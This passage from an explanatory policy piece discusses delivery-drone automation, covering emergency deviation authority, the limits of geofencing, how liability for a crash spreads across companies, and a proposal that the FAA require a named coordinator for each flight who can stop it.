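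For a delivery drone that is often reasonable, because there is nobody on board to protect and little that a commander could do from an office. But ICAO's rules and Part 107 both allow a commander to break the rules in an emergency, when following them would be worse. If a drone's motor is failing above a busy road and the only open ground nearby lies inside a boundary that its software won't cross, a commander with the right controls could send it across. The company could write that exception into the software in advance, but only if somebody there has thought of it, and a coordinator with three commands can't add it during the flight.

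A company is usually better placed than an individual to answer for a crash. It can pay for the damage, it holds the records, and it can change the procedure for every later flight. But it can also spread the blame. If a drone hits a helicopter because its traffic data were wrong, the operator may blame the data supplier, the supplier may blame the maker of the receiver, and the maker may blame the operator's maintenance. Crowell & Moring note that an operator could also be its own data supplier, which leaves fewer companies to blame but means that nobody outside the company is checking the data. The audits that AOPA's coalition asked for would help with this.

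The FAA could close most of the gap without requiring pilot certificates again. It could require a company to name the coordinator for each flight who may stop it without asking anyone, or to declare that there isn't one. A company that declared no such coordinator would have to justify the flight on the reliability of its automation alone.
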